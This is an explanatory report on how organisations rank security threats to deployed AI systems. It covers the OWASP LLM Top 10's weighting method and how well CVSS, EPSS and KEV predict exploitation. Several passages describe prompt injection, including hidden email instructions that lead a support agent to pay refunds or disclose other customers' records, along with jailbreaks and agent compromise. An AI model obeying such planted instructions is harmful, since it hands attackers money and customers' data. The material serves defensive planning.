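# Ranking AI Security Threats: Observed Attacks, Theoretical Severity and Limited Budgets

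## What does it mean to rank threats to an AI system?

Threat ranking is the part of security planning in which an organisation decides which possible attacks to defend against first. Organisations need to rank threats because their resources are limited. A team might list ten threats to its AI systems but have enough money and engineering time for only three defences this year, so its ranking largely determines which three it builds. In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 198 works on attacks and defences for systems built on large language models (LLMs, the AI behind chatbots). They write that researchers have described so many threats that it is hard even to identify those that apply to a particular system.

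Security specialists disagree about how to rank threats. Some start from the attacks criminals have carried out and the losses they caused. Others start from how severe an attack could be, based on expert judgment or standard scoring formulas. Both sides use the same few terms, often loosely, so we need to define those terms and specify what is under attack before comparing the two approaches.

### The parts of a deployed AI system

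The model is only one part of what an organisation runs. Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the centre wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, lists external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows alongside it. Google's *SAIF risk map components* adds the layer underneath, such as the code that runs the model and the servers that store it. For a company that rents its models from a provider, the parts that matter most are these:

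- Model: a program whose behaviour comes from numbers (weights) set during training. Attackers write jailbreaks, prompts that get past the model's safeguards, to obtain output that its maker meant it to refuse.
- Prompt and context: the text that the model receives with each request, including the company's own instructions. A user can type instructions that override the company's, which is the direct form of prompt injection.
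- Connected data: the emails, web pages and records that the system fetches and adds to the context. An attacker can hide instructions in an email and wait for the model to read them, which is indirect prompt injection.
- Tools: functions through which the model acts, such as sending email or running code; an AI system with tools is an agent. A user with few permissions can talk an agent with many into doing what the user could not do directly, a pattern that security engineers call the confused deputy.
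- Gateway and workflow servers: a gateway passes requests from the company's applications to model providers, and a workflow server runs the automated steps around them. An attacker who finds an unpatched flaw in either may be able to run code on it and read the secrets it stores.
- Provider accounts and keys: the company identifies itself to a model provider with API keys, strings of characters that work like passwords. A thief who copies a key can run models at the company's expense.
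- Third-party packages: code libraries that outsiders publish and the company's programmers install. An attacker can take over a popular package and publish a version that steals passwords and keys from whoever installs it.

The attack on packages happened on a large scale in March 2026, when attackers got hold of a token that let them publish new versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects applications to many model providers. PyPI, the public index where Python programmers get their packages, says in its *Incident Report* (2026) that users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times in the two hours and 32 minutes they were available. This figure doesn't measure the number of victims, since one company's automated systems can download the same package many times a day. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs took the newest version available.

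Much of this list has little to do with AI. *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), a study by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for the British government, counts a weakness as specific to AI only if it would not exist without the AI. That test includes jailbreaks and prompt injection but excludes stolen keys, server flaws and malicious packages. A team that lists only threats specific to AI will therefore leave out several of the ways attackers can get into its systems.

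Attacks also spread from one part of a system to another. In one scenario from the Australian guidance, an organisation runs an agent that sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without checking what permissions it needs. An attacker compromises the component and can use the agent's account-management functions, because the agent still relies on permission checks it made at start-up. The agent is not properly isolated from the agents that handle billing and refunds, so the attacker moves on to those. The scenario is hypothetical, but each step relies on an ordinary weakness. A ranking that treats third-party components, permissions and refunds as unrelated entries would miss how a weakness in one can expose the next.

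The relevant threats also differ between organisations. In Moia and colleagues' analysis, reverse engineering threatens only models that run on users' own devices, while overloading a model with slow background tasks is a threat to models on servers. *AI Threats*, a No Starch Press textbook chapter on modelling such attacks, contrasts a start-up that builds on a rented GPT model with a multinational that sells AI products to heavily regulated clients. The two would need quite different threat profiles.

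### Threats, flaws and attacks

The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists around twenty official definitions of *threat*. Most define a threat as any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation through its information systems. Some add the potential for an attacker to exploit a particular vulnerability, and one instead defines a threat as the likelihood of a harmful event. For ranking attacks, it works better to define a threat more narrowly, as a way someone could harm an AI system or harm others through it. This definition excludes mistakes a model makes unprovoked.

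A vulnerability, or flaw, is a specific weakness in a product or system that an attacker can use. For example, the theft of provider keys is a threat, and a missing login check in one version of a gateway is a flaw that makes the theft easier. Installing the fixed version removes the flaw but not the threat, because thieves can still get keys from a programmer's laptop.

A proof of concept demonstrates that someone can exploit a flaw. Observed exploitation is evidence that real attackers have used a flaw or technique against real systems. In *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA counts a failed attack as exploitation, even one on a honeypot (a decoy machine set up to attract attackers), because the attacker meant to succeed. It does not count scanning the internet for vulnerable machines, security research, or publishing a proof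 of concept. CISA accepts that a public proof of concept can make attacks more likely, but says it does not show that any have happened or will happen.

CISA's definition requires an attacker to execute malicious code without the owner's permission. That fits a flaw in a gateway, but it fits some attacks on agents poorly. For example, an attacker might email a support agent a persuasive paragraph that leads it to issue a refund. No malicious code runs, and the company itself gave the agent the power to pay. The broader wording covers both cases because it includes techniques as well as flaws.

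People still mix demonstrations with real attacks. The British government study gathered 23 case studies of cyber attacks linked to AI weaknesses, including both real events and theoretical proofs of concept. Such a collection helps readers learn what can go wrong, but it would be a misleading guide to how often, because researchers choose what to demonstrate for different reasons than criminals choose what to attack.

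Severity is how much harm an attack could do if it succeeded. Likelihood is harder to define. NIST's entry for the term has two main definitions, one being the chance of something happening and the other a weighted, subjective judgement of the probability that a threat is capable of exploiting a vulnerability. An attack can score high on the second definition and still almost never occur if nobody has a reason to attempt it. For planning a budget, the useful quantity is how many times a year the organisation should expect the attack to occur.

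### Why severity and expected loss can disagree

Multiplying that frequency by the average cost of one event gives the expected annual loss, which security textbooks call annual loss expectancy. Washington State University's *Quantitative Risk Assessment* (2023), a student worksheet, gives the example of a firm that owns about 1,000 smartphones worth $500 each. Employees lost or damaged 75 of them in the past year, so the expected annual loss is 75 × $500, or $37,500. This figure helps a firm decide which defences to buy. In an example from Risky Thinking's *Annualized Loss Expectancy (Definition)*, a threat with an expected loss of $5,000 a year may not justify a defence that costs $10,000 a year.

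Suppose a hypothetical firm that has trained a valuable model faces two threats. The first is theft of the model, which would cost the firm $4 million and which it expects once in 200 years. The second is misuse of stolen provider keys, which would cost $15,000 per incident and which it expects four times a year.

| Threat | Cost of one event | Events per year | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
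| Theft of the model | $4,000,000 | 0.005 | $20,000 |
| Misuse of stolen keys | $15,000 | 4 | $60,000 |

Theft of the model ranks first by severity, by a factor of more than 250, but misuse of keys ranks first by expected loss, by a factor of three. Both rankings are calculated correctly. They measure different things, and a firm that has not decided which measure to use can argue indefinitely about which threat comes first.

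The example also shows that a ranking by expected loss is fragile when a threat is rare. The two threats would tie if the firm expected theft of the model once in about 67 years instead of once in 200. The firm could hardly learn from experience which rate is right, because if thefts occur at random, the chance of a decade without one is about 95% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher. The rate of phone losses is easier to estimate because the firm has 75 of them in a year.

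An average also doesn't show how the loss is distributed. Theft of the model costs nothing in nearly every year and $4 million in a very rare one. A firm that could not survive losing $4 million has a reason to care about that threat that the $20,000 average does not reflect.

### Ranking threats, flaws and defences

People use the phrase "ranking threats" for three separate jobs, each with its own evidence.

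Ranking threat categories means ordering broad types of attack, such as prompt injection or malicious packages. The best-known example for language models is the Top 10 list from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. Such a ranking helps a team decide which threats to look at first, but it doesn't include specific steps to take.

Ranking individual flaws means deciding which software to patch first. Each flaw is a weakness in a particular product, and most have a public identifier called a CVE. Teams sort flaws by severity score (CVSS), estimated chance of exploitation (EPSS), or whether they appear on a list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV). US civilian federal agencies must address flaws on CISA's KEV list by set deadlines, and CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE and a clear remedy. A company's decision to let an agent pay refunds without approval would normally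 have neither, however dangerous it was.

Ranking defences means deciding which ones to spend money on buying or building. The ranking need not match the ranking of threats, because one defence can weaken several attacks and a serious threat may have no affordable defence. Moia and colleagues list 47 defensive techniques and mark which attack strategies each one weakens. They mark developer training as weakening every strategy, and human approval of an agent's actions as weakening only one. The marks show whether a technique helps but not how much, so it would be a mistake to buy training first on that basis.

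The LiteLLM attack looks different in each ranking. In a ranking of categories, it is further evidence about third-party packages. The people who patch software had to find out at once whether any machine had installed version 1.82.7 or 1.82.8, the two malicious releases in the timeline from Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. The people choosing defences had a reason to use a setting, recommended by PyPI, that makes a programmer's tools ignore any package version less than, say, three days old. That delay is many times longer than the malicious LiteLLM releases were available. It also holds back urgent security fixes unless the team makes an exception for them.

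### Attacks on AI and crimes that use AI

A criminal who clones an executive's voice to trick a finance clerk into making a payment has used AI but has not attacked an AI system. Protecting the company's models, agents and keys would not stop that fraud. NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) uses the label "Secure" for protecting an organisation's AI systems and "Thwart" for resisting attackers who use AI. A third label, "Defend", covers using AI in one's own security work. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page, which now uses the term "super intelligence" instead of AI, lists the draft as under review after public comment.

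Attackers' use of AI can make attacks on AI systems more likely. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), attackers increasingly use AI to develop attacks faster and launch them at scale, for example by automating the search for targets. If that makes exposed gateways easier to find, a company should expect more attempts on its gateway each year. Its expected annual loss could then rise even if the damage from each successful break-in stayed the same.

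### An example company

An invented company illustrates these choices. It has 300 staff and rents its models from outside providers. A support agent reads customers' emails and can issue refunds. The programmers use coding assistants. The company also hosts its own gateway and workflow server, which hold the keys to its accounts with the model providers.

Model theft is hardly a threat to this company because it has no models of its own. Indirect prompt injection requires no break-in, since anyone who knows the support address can send text to an agent that can pay out money. The coding assistants work on machines where programmers install third-party packages and may keep passwords and keys. A single flaw in the gateway or workflow server could expose the keys to several providers.

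The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent that reads customers' correspondence and pays refunds goes beyond that advice. The company could stop the agent from paying refunds, which would remove one way to lose money but give support staff more work. This would not make the company's provider keys any safer.

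## How does the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications arrive at its order?

A company with no attack history of its own can start from an existing ranking. For language models, the usual choice is the Top 10 for LLM Applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes all its guidance for free. Splunk's *The OWASP Top 10 Explained* dates OWASP's original Top 10, for web applications, to 2003. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes such lists as a way for developers, data scientists and security staff to set priorities.

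The LLM list has no legal force, but Respan, a company that sells security tests for AI agents, says auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's material as a baseline. A firm may therefore have to answer questions about the ten entries even if it ranks its own threats differently.

### From expert vote to weighted vote

OWASP published the first edition in 2023. Project founder Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the risks were purely theoretical at the time. OWASP had almost no attacks to count, so it asked practitioners which risks mattered most and ranked the answers.

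The second edition, labelled 2025, dates from November 2024. According to malware.news, the project surveyed application security specialists while preparing it, asking about emerging risks that might not yet appear in its data. OWASP then settled the list through brainstorming, voting and feedback from practitioners. Its community had more than 500 members by then, but the order still depended on their judgement.

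For the third edition, released in August 2026, OWASP again held a vote among hundreds of practitioners. It also collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, and built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to read them. OWASP set aside 1,075 records, about 14%, because they lacked enough detail to sort, which left 6,639. The vote counts for 75% of the final order and the sorted records for 25%.

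The project leads defend this split by calling the list "a consensus product", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). They did not want one noisy year of data to overturn practitioners' judgement, but they still wanted the data to matter. They say a quarter of the weight can move an entry by a tier when the vote and the record differ sharply. These reasons support giving the vote more weight than the record, but they don't explain why the vote should get 75% rather than 60% or 90%, so the split is itself an expert judgement.

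### The 2026 order

The table gives the order of the 2026 edition. OWASP has renamed and merged several entries, so the 2023 places come from Respan's mapping of old entries to their nearest current equivalents.

| 2026 place | Entry | What it covers | 2025 place | 2023 place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 1 (no change) | 1 |
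| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data that reaches people who should not have it | 2 (no change) | 6 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | More functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs | 6 (up 3) | 8 |
| 4 | Supply chain | Tampered models, packages or data sets from outside suppliers | 3 (down 1) | 5 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Corrupted training or reference data, including hidden triggers | 4 (down 1) | 3 |
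| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use that stops a service, runs up a bill or copies a model | 10 (up 4) | 4 |
| 7 | Misinformation | Wrong but believable output that people or programs act on | 9 (up 2) | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Leaks of instructions and other text that users are not meant to see | 7 (down 1) | None |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the search system that selects text for the model to read | 8 (down 1) | None |
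| 10 | Improper output handling | Model output that other software uses without checking it | 5 (down 5) | 2 |

The record did not cause most of this movement. Unbounded consumption climbed furthest, and Help Net Security attributes its rise to practitioners, who now worry more about attackers running up costs. Excessive agency rose because the vote and the record both supported a higher rank. Misinformation is the only entry whose rise the published accounts attribute to the record overriding the vote. OWASP also took a new vote for 2026, so comparing the 2025 and 2026 lists can't isolate the effect of the new data. Isolating it would require the order that the 2026 vote alone would have produced.

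A drop in rank doesn't mean that a risk has shrunk, either. Improper output handling fell from second in 2023 to last in 2026, while OWASP widened the entry to include insecure code written by AI assistants. Advait Patel, a security engineer who created a tool for OWASP, told ReversingLabs that the entry fell because everything above it had become more urgent. A ranking also doesn't show how much more important one risk is than another. The tenth risk could be nearly as important as the fifth or only a small fraction as important, and a team dividing up a budget needs to know which.

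Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disputes the new third place. He argued to ReversingLabs that an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting it could leave a company less secure. He is mainly objecting to one defence, which is to limit an agent's powers. His argument doesn't show that too much power rarely causes damage, and a support agent that pays refunds doesn't need to repair itself.

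### The two large gaps

Prompt injection came first in the vote, but it would not have made the top ten by raw number of records. OWASP attributes this to a "defence effect", in which teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases and the count understates the risk. Testing that explanation requires evidence about what the incident record misses.

Practitioners also had reasons to vote for prompt injection that don't depend on counts. A web developer can send a database its commands and data separately, so that the data is never run as a command, but a language model receives both as a single stream of text. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that every defence therefore lowers the chance of an attack succeeding without bringing it to zero. Wilson said the project's members once thought careful developers could largely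 avoid the problem, and that this had proved false. These are good reasons to think prompt injection is hard to fix, but they give little indication of how many times a year criminals will try it on a given company.

Misinformation shows the opposite pattern, with voters ranking it near the bottom although it ranks near the top in the record. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) calls this the widest gap on the list. Invicti, which sells tools for testing web applications, suggests voters were still thinking of chatbots that give a person a wrong answer. When an agent acts on a wrong answer, the mistake can go straight into a company's code or accounts.

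Patel said the vote measures what practitioners worry about, while the record measures what has gone wrong. If so, a weighted average of the two has no natural unit. It isn't a probability or an expected loss, so a company can't use it to calculate how much to spend.

### Checking the arithmetic

The simplest way to combine the two rankings is to average the ranks, counting the vote three times as much as the record. The next table does this, and lower averages rank higher. Some of the ranks are assumptions. Prompt injection is outside the top ten on the record, so the table puts it 11th, the highest rank it could have. Invicti and Respan report that the vote and the record agree on sensitive information disclosure but give no ranks, so the table puts it second on both. It treats excessive agency the same way. For misinformation, it converts "near the bottom" to ninth and "near the top" to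 second.

| Entry | Vote rank | Record rank | Weighted average | Published place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 3 |
| Prompt injection | 1 | 11 | 3.50 | 1 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 2 | 7.25 | 7 |

Misinformation ends up about where OWASP put it, but prompt injection comes third instead of first. This result doesn't depend much on the assumptions. Sensitive information disclosure would still rank above prompt injection if it placed anywhere from first to seventh in the record. If it placed second in both the vote and the record, prompt injection could lead only if the vote had more than 90% of the weight. OWASP therefore probably did not use a 75-to-25 weighted average of ranks.

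Averaging scores could produce the published order, because scores preserve the size of a lead. Suppose that prompt injection scored 95 out of 100 in the vote and 5 on the record, while sensitive information disclosure scored 60 and 90. Prompt injection would then average 0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 5 = 72.5, and sensitive information disclosure 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 90 = 67.5. In general, prompt injection stays ahead if its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit on the record. OWASP might instead have sorted the entries into tiers and used the record to move each entry by at most one tier, which would fit the leads' remark about tiers.

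Another possibility is that the leads kept prompt injection first by judgement. Invicti calls the defence effect the main reason it ranks first despite the data, but ReversingLabs reports that the balance of vote and record determines every final place. The defence effect is only a comment on the result if a formula produced the order. If the leads relied on it to keep prompt injection first, they overruled the record where it was supposed to test the vote.

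Help Net Security, Invicti and ReversingLabs all report the weights but not the scale OWASP applied them to. Their readers therefore can't reproduce the order or work out how far prompt injection was ahead of second place.

### What the 6,639 records count

Many of the 6,639 records that OWASP and most of the press call "incidents" may not be attacks. A vulnerability database lists disclosed flaws, and researchers disclose many that no criminal has used. A database of AI harms can include accidents. The published accounts don't break the records down by source, or into attacks, accidents and unused flaws, so it would be wrong to describe them all as observed attacks.

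The mix matters most for misinformation, since accidents probably account for much of its high place on the record. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant invents a flaw and files an urgent report, and an engineer spends three hours looking for the flaw. The company loses money, but there is no attacker to defend against. An attacker could cause a similar error on purpose, for instance by planting false documents where a model will find them. A company deciding how to spend a security budget would want to separate the two cases, but the single "misinformation" entry combines them.

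The classifiers also had to decide where each record belonged, and the entries overlap. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), from a Swiss site on cyber security, describes a diagram in which OWASP arranges the ten entries in three rings:

- Entry points, on the outside: prompt injection, supply chain, and data and model poisoning.
- Amplifiers, in the middle: excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling.
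- Impacts, at the centre: sensitive information disclosure, unbounded consumption and misinformation.

One attack can pass through all three rings. Suppose someone hides instructions in an email to the example company's support agent, and the agent, which can look up any account, replies with other customers' records. The attack enters by prompt injection, the agent's excessive permissions make it worse, and the damage is disclosure of sensitive information. If the classifiers file such cases by damage, only the count for disclosure goes up, however often attackers use prompt injection. Wilson's account to ReversingLabs doesn't include the rule for such cases or the classifiers' error rate.

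Even if every record were sorted correctly, the count would give a flaw that a researcher reported and the vendor fixed the same week as much weight as a theft that cost a company millions. The count also has no denominator, because nobody knows how many LLM applications the 7,714 records come from. An entry could therefore rise simply because more companies had started using the feature it concerns. OWASP's 2025 list for web applications, by contrast, draws on data covering more than 2.8 million applications, according to Respan, so one can estimate what share of them has a given flaw.

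OWASP's public round-ups of AI exploits are a different and much smaller collection than these records. The edition covering January 1 to April 11, 2026 documents eight major incidents, according to Claw Times, a news site about AI agents. Some of the eight may also be among the 7,714. One of the eight is a crime committed with AI rather than an attack on an AI system. Attackers who breached Mexican government agencies used Anthropic's Claude to automate their reconnaissance and develop exploits.

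### The list for agents and the scoring system

In December 2025 OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The LLM list covers models used as one component of an application. OWASP assigns a risk to the agentic list once the model can call tools, keep memories between sessions and trigger events elsewhere.

Real systems often sit on both sides of that boundary. Excessive agency is still on the LLM list, though it is hard to imagine in a system without tools. The agentic list has an entry for memory and context poisoning, in which an attacker plants text that an agent will remember and rely on later. The LLM list covers much the same attack under prompt injection. Respan reports that OWASP advises reading both lists. That is sensible for the example company's support agent, but adding the two lists together would count some threats twice.

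OWASP also has an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). AI Era's *OWASP*, an online reference page, describes it as an extension of version 4.0 of the CVSS severity score, so it rates individual flaws rather than broad categories. An appendix to the 2026 LLM list maps its entries to AIVSS and eight other frameworks. A team can use this mapping to find related guidance, but not to convert a category's rank into a severity score for a particular flaw.

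### What a generic list can do for a company

The best argument for a generic list is that people forget things. In *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, Eric (2026), a Taiwanese blogger on AI security, describes a small test of this. Before opening the 2026 list, Eric wrote down the three most important risks from memory: prompt injection, excessive permissions and revealing too much information. These matched four of OWASP's entries but missed supply chain, poisoning, unbounded consumption and misinformation. One blogger's memory is thin evidence, but all three risks Eric listed arise while the system is answering a request, whereas two of the omissions, supply chain attacks and poisoning, can happen long before anyone sends one.

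A shared list also saves people from defining their terms every time. A customer can ask a supplier what it does about excessive agency, and both can look up the same description. This works only if they use the same edition. The code LLM06 meant excessive agency in the 2025 list but means unbounded consumption in the 2026 one. Eric found that OWASP's main page for the list still showed the 2025 edition, with a statement that there was no newer one, after OWASP had posted the 2026 edition elsewhere on the site.

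Companies without data of their own have the most to gain from the ranking. The votes of several hundred people who have defended many systems are better than no evidence, and the 2026 edition at least compares those votes with outside records. OWASP (2026) reports more than 10,000 downloads in the first 48 hours, which shows high demand for such guidance but is not evidence that the order is right.

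Some critics worry about who votes and who pays for the work. Wilson is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security company. The project's new sponsors in 2026 include F5, WitnessAI and Evoke Security, which sell security products. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, says in OWASP's announcement that the new place of excessive agency "tells enterprises where to start". People who sell defences against an attack have a commercial reason to rank it highly. They also see more of it than most people do, so the project would lose a lot of knowledge by excluding them. No published account shows that a sponsor influenced the order. Publishing the votes by type of employer would let outsiders check whether vendors ranked the risks differently from other voters.

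The breadth of the categories is a more serious problem for anyone planning a budget. Unbounded consumption covers both copying a model by sending it huge numbers of queries and running up a bill with a stolen key. These attacks differ greatly in how often they happen, what they cost and how a company would stop them, yet they share sixth place. The categories also tend to grow, because OWASP added the new attacks of 2026 to existing entries to avoid fragmenting the list. For example, it put attacks hidden in images and audio under prompt injection.

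Above all, OWASP can't know what a particular company runs. Eric reads the ring diagram as a reason not to expect a standard answer about what to fix first. Attacks move inwards from the outer ring, but defenders should start at the centre by deciding which kind of damage would be worst for them. On his reading, that decision is the most important step, and it comes before anyone looks at the OWASP ranking.

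Respan recommends going through the ten entries and naming the feature of your own system that makes each possible. At the example company, prompt injection and excessive agency clearly belong near the top because of the refund agent. Supply chain covers the packages that the company's programmers install. Poisoning matters less than its fifth place suggests because the company trains no models, though someone could still tamper with documents that the support agent consults. A missing login check on the company's gateway, however, doesn't fit neatly under any of the ten entries.

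## Do severity scores predict which software flaws are attacked?

OWASP's list has no obvious place for a missing login check on a gateway, but security teams have ranked flaws of that kind for years. Publicly disclosed software flaws usually have an identifier and a severity score, and several organisations record which ones attackers use, so researchers can check whether attackers choose the flaws with the highest scores. Severity predicts attacks only weakly. Attackers are somewhat more likely to exploit a severe flaw than a mild one, but they leave most severe flaws alone, so a team that patches by severity spends most of its time on flaws that nobody attacks.

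### What a CVSS score measures

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each flaw a base score from 0 to 10, which a formula calculates from the scorer's answers to a fixed set of questions. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, the questions include how complex an attack would be, what privileges the attacker needs, and how much a successful attack would harm the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet take over a server without logging in typically scores 9.8.

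CISA acknowledged in *BOD 22-01*, its 2021 directive on exploited flaws, that the base severity score doesn't account for whether anyone is using a flaw in attacks. The score also doesn't reflect where a company runs the software, so a flaw scores the same on a public server as on an isolated test machine.

A flaw's severity score can depend on who assigns it. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes its own scores alongside those of software makers and other organisations. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) describes one flaw, CVE-2025-68613, that had a score of 9.9 from an outside provider a week after it was published. By day 30, NVD had scored it 8.8, which was low enough to drop it from a list of the most severe 5%. CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list in March 2026.

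### How EPSS estimates the chance of exploitation

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) publishes both EPSS and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

FIRST's *The EPSS Model* explains that the developers collect information about every published flaw and, separately, daily evidence of exploitation. They train a model to find which features of a flaw are associated with exploitation, measure its performance and adjust it. Every day they feed in new information and publish a new probability of exploitation for each flaw. According to Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, the features include the vendor, the flaw's age, words in its description, online mentions, publicly available exploit code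 and the CVSS answers. Severity is therefore one of many inputs to EPSS.

The EPSS probability is updated daily, so it can change substantially. For CVE-2025-68613, it rose from 3.5% a week after publication to 63.8% by day 30, while the flaw's severity score fell.

Koscinski and colleagues note that EPSS doesn't estimate the damage an attack would do or consider a company's own defences, and that FIRST doesn't release the underlying data or the model. *FORGE* (2026), a paper on automated testing of exploits, adds that EPSS relies heavily on the existence of exploit code without checking that the code works. The paper also cites two analyses in which EPSS scores were often low or missing when severe flaws joined CISA's KEV list. Risk Based Prioritization's *Introduction to EPSS* quotes FIRST's advice that evidence of real exploitation should override the score.

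The latest evaluation, *EPSS V5 Is Here*, comes from Empirical Security, the company that builds the model. Version 5, released on 15 June 2026, covers all published CVEs, more than 318,000 in total. It scored 0.633 on a measure that rewards ranking exploited flaws above unexploited ones. Version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data, random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect model would score 1. Version 5 is a clear improvement, but a team can't tell from this measure how many flaws it would have to patch for a given level of protection.

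### What a KEV list adds

A KEV catalog lists flaws that attackers have already exploited. CISA requires reliable evidence of exploitation before it adds a flaw, so a team can rely on an entry much more than on a high EPSS score.

A flaw's absence from CISA's list is much weaker evidence about attacks than its presence. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly listed flaws against its "canaries", real vulnerable machines put online to observe attacks. CISA had listed only 12 of the 61. An entry's date records when CISA listed the flaw, and the attacks may have begun much earlier.

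Scoring systems often disagree about which flaws to fix first. Koscinski and colleagues compared CVSS, EPSS and two other systems on 600 flaws in Microsoft products. Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of every system, according to *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026), a paper on securing corporate networks. Some disagreement is natural because the systems measure different things, but a team still has to choose one order for patching.

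### Measuring a patching rule

Two measures show how well a patching rule works. Coverage (recall) is the share of exploited flaws that the rule selects for patching. Efficiency (precision) is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit.

Suppose a company has 1,000 unpatched flaws and attackers will exploit 10 of them. Patching every flaw with a severity score of 9 or more would fix 150 flaws, including three of the 10. Coverage would be 3/10, or 30%, and efficiency would be 3/150, or 2%. If the company instead patched the 100 flaws with the highest EPSS scores, and those included six of the 10, coverage would be 60% and efficiency 6%. In this invented example, using EPSS fixes twice as many exploited flaws while patching two-thirds as many flaws overall.

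Coverage usually matters more to the company, because each exploited flaw it leaves unpatched could lead to a break-in. The company could reach 100% coverage by patching everything if it had enough staff, but with limited staff, its coverage depends on its efficiency.

### Testing severity against real attacks

The classic test, *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (Allodi and Massacci, 2014), used the same method that researchers in the 1950s used to link smoking to lung cancer. Those researchers compared how many lung cancer patients smoked with how many similar people without cancer did. Allodi and Massacci compared exploited flaws with similar flaws, treating a high CVSS score as the possible risk factor.

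*My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (2013), an earlier version of the study, concluded that fixing flaws just because they have a high CVSS score barely reduces risk. Prioritising flaws with a public proof of concept helped somewhat more. Prioritising flaws whose exploits were for sale on black markets helped most, and the paper compared the benefit to that of wearing a seat belt. The data are now more than a decade old, but in later tests, signs of attackers' interest also predicted exploitation better than severity did.

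Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, written by the makers of EPSS, compares the system's fourth version with the rule "patch everything scored 7 or more". When each caught about 75% of exploited flaws, the severity rule required patching about half of all flaws and the EPSS rule required patching 6%.

Martinuz and Ceravolo ran an independent and harder test. For each flaw published between mid-March and December 2025, they reconstructed the scores as they stood 30 days after publication. EPSS scores tend to rise once attacks begin, so using today's scores would overstate how well EPSS predicts attacks. They excluded flaws already on CISA's KEV list and checked which of the rest CISA added over the following 180 days. They then repeated the test on flaws published in the first three months of 2026.

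The table summarizes both studies. The second test uses a severity cutoff of 9.8 or more, which selects about as many flaws as the top 10% by EPSS. A cutoff of 9 or more would select more.

| Flaws tested | Rule | Share of flaws selected | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scored CVEs | CVSS 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |
| All scored CVEs | EPSS v4, set to similar coverage | 6% | About 75% | 47% |
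| Published March to December 2025 | CVSS 9.8 or more | 10.4% | 22.5% (9 of 40) | 0.23% |
| Published March to December 2025 | Top 10% by EPSS v4 | 10.0% | 50.0% (20 of 40) | 0.52% |
| Published January to March 2026 | CVSS 9.8 or more | 10.6% | 45.5% (5 of 11) | 0.31% |
| Published January to March 2026 | Top 10% by EPSS v4 | 10.0% | 27.3% (3 of 11) | 0.20% |

Severity scores predict exploitation better than chance, but much less well than EPSS did in these tests. A team that picked half of all flaws at random would expect to catch half of the exploited ones. Patching every flaw scored 7 or more means selecting 50.7% of all flaws and catches 74.6% of the exploited ones, about 1.5 times as many as chance. On the 2025 flaws, a severity cut-off of 9.8 does about 2.2 times as well as chance, and EPSS does five times as well.

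EPSS lost the early 2026 comparison, but that result rests on only 11 exploited flaws, and a difference of two would reverse it. It does show that EPSS won't win in every period. Martinuz and Ceravolo decline to give a general verdict. They tested version 4 of EPSS because version 5 came out after their last decision date.

The two tests' efficiency figures, 47% and 0.52%, differ mostly because the tests count different events. Empirical Security counts any exploitation over the next 30 days, which it sees for about 12,000 flaws a month, including some that attackers have used for years. Martinuz and Ceravolo count only recent flaws newly added to CISA's much shorter list. Predicting that attacks will continue is probably much easier than predicting that they will start. The 47% figure therefore doesn't mean that about half of a company's EPSS-guided patches would stop an attack.

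Another practical drawback of severity scores is that too many flaws share the same one. CVSS has at most 101 possible values, and thousands of flaws score exactly 9.8. When Martinuz and Ceravolo limited the 2025 list to 5% of flaws, or 1,919 places, flaws scoring above 9.8 filled only 241. They filled the other 1,678 with flaws tied at 9.8, in order of publication. The resulting list included five of the 40 exploited flaws, and the best possible choice among the tied flaws would have raised that to nine. The EPSS list of the same length included 16.

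At the 5% limit, 21 of the 40 exploited flaws in 2025 and six of the 11 in early 2026 were on neither list. A team that can patch only one flaw in 20 should expect to miss many attacks whichever score it uses, so it needs some protection that doesn't depend on predicting which flaws will be attacked.
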